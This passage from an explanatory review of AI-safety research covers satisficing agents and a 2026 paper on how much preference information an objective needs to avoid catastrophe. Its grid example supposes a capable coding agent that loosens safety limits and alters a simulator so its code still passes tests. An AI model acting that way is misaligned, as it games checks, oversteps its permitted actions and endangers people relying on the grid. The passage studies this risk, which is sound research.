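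The same problem arises in the coding system, because a target for the average score doesn't limit the density ratio. If the owners ask for an average score of 2.5, the system could use best-of-100 for every request, with a risk of at most 0.0001. It could also use best-of-1,000 for 77 per cent of requests and a single draw for the rest, which would give the same average score but could make the risk nearly eight times higher.

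SatisfIA's approach also requires designers to write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from what the agent learns. This excludes a single neural network that learns to choose its own actions, as most current language models do. If a useful plan and a harmful one give the same measured result, both meet the same target, so the agent would need other information to tell them apart.

### Limiting capability

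Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a flawed objective is catastrophic only when the agent pursuing it is capable enough. They consider objectives that depend on outcomes rather than actions. In their example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and its objective rewards fewer outages. A weak agent would struggle to get any change accepted, but a very capable one might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

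Catastrophe here means an average true reward below a threshold V. This threshold is no higher than what the best policy could achieve without knowing anything about the environment or people's preferences, so a catastrophic agent does worse than that policy would.

The main theorem gives the minimum information that an objective must contain about people's preferences if a fully capable agent is to avoid catastrophe:

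information ≥ (1/a)·[V·log₂(V/v) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))].

Here, v is the average true reward from optimising an unrelated objective, plus half a standard deviation. Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and a is the highest of these averages. If most outcomes are impossible in any given environment, a is tiny, and the objective has to cover many alternatives.

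With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and a = 10⁻⁹, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. Developers already train on far more data, although only information about people's preferences counts toward the minimum. Marklund and colleagues arrive at prohibitive amounts by assuming that a single safe outcome could take terabytes to specify and that an objective might need to cover millions or billions of them. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on those estimates.

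They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information an objective is allowed to contain, some objective within that limit does better than the best uninformed policy at some positive level of optimisation pressure. This requires only that the best uninformed policies don't all perform equally well in the actual environment. The proof, which limits pressure with a KL penalty, shows that a useful level exists but doesn't give developers a way to find it for the objective they have.

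The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with identical values but no generalisation between groups. People's preferences have much more structure than that, so specifying a real objective might take less information. The theorems also concern agents that actively optimise a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether they apply to models that developers train for a limited time and then deploy unchanged, as is common today.

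The claim that simple or random behaviour is safe does not hold in every setting. The coding model in the running example writes the record-wiping flaw by accident once in a million programs, and this doesn't require great capability. Limiting capability would prevent a search from making the flaw more common, but would not remove the flaw.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an AI system's capability also limits its usefulness. They suggest that agents could instead keep learning what people want while working, by asking about outcomes they are unsure of and getting feedback on their actions. The paper's theorems don't cover this case because they assume that designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
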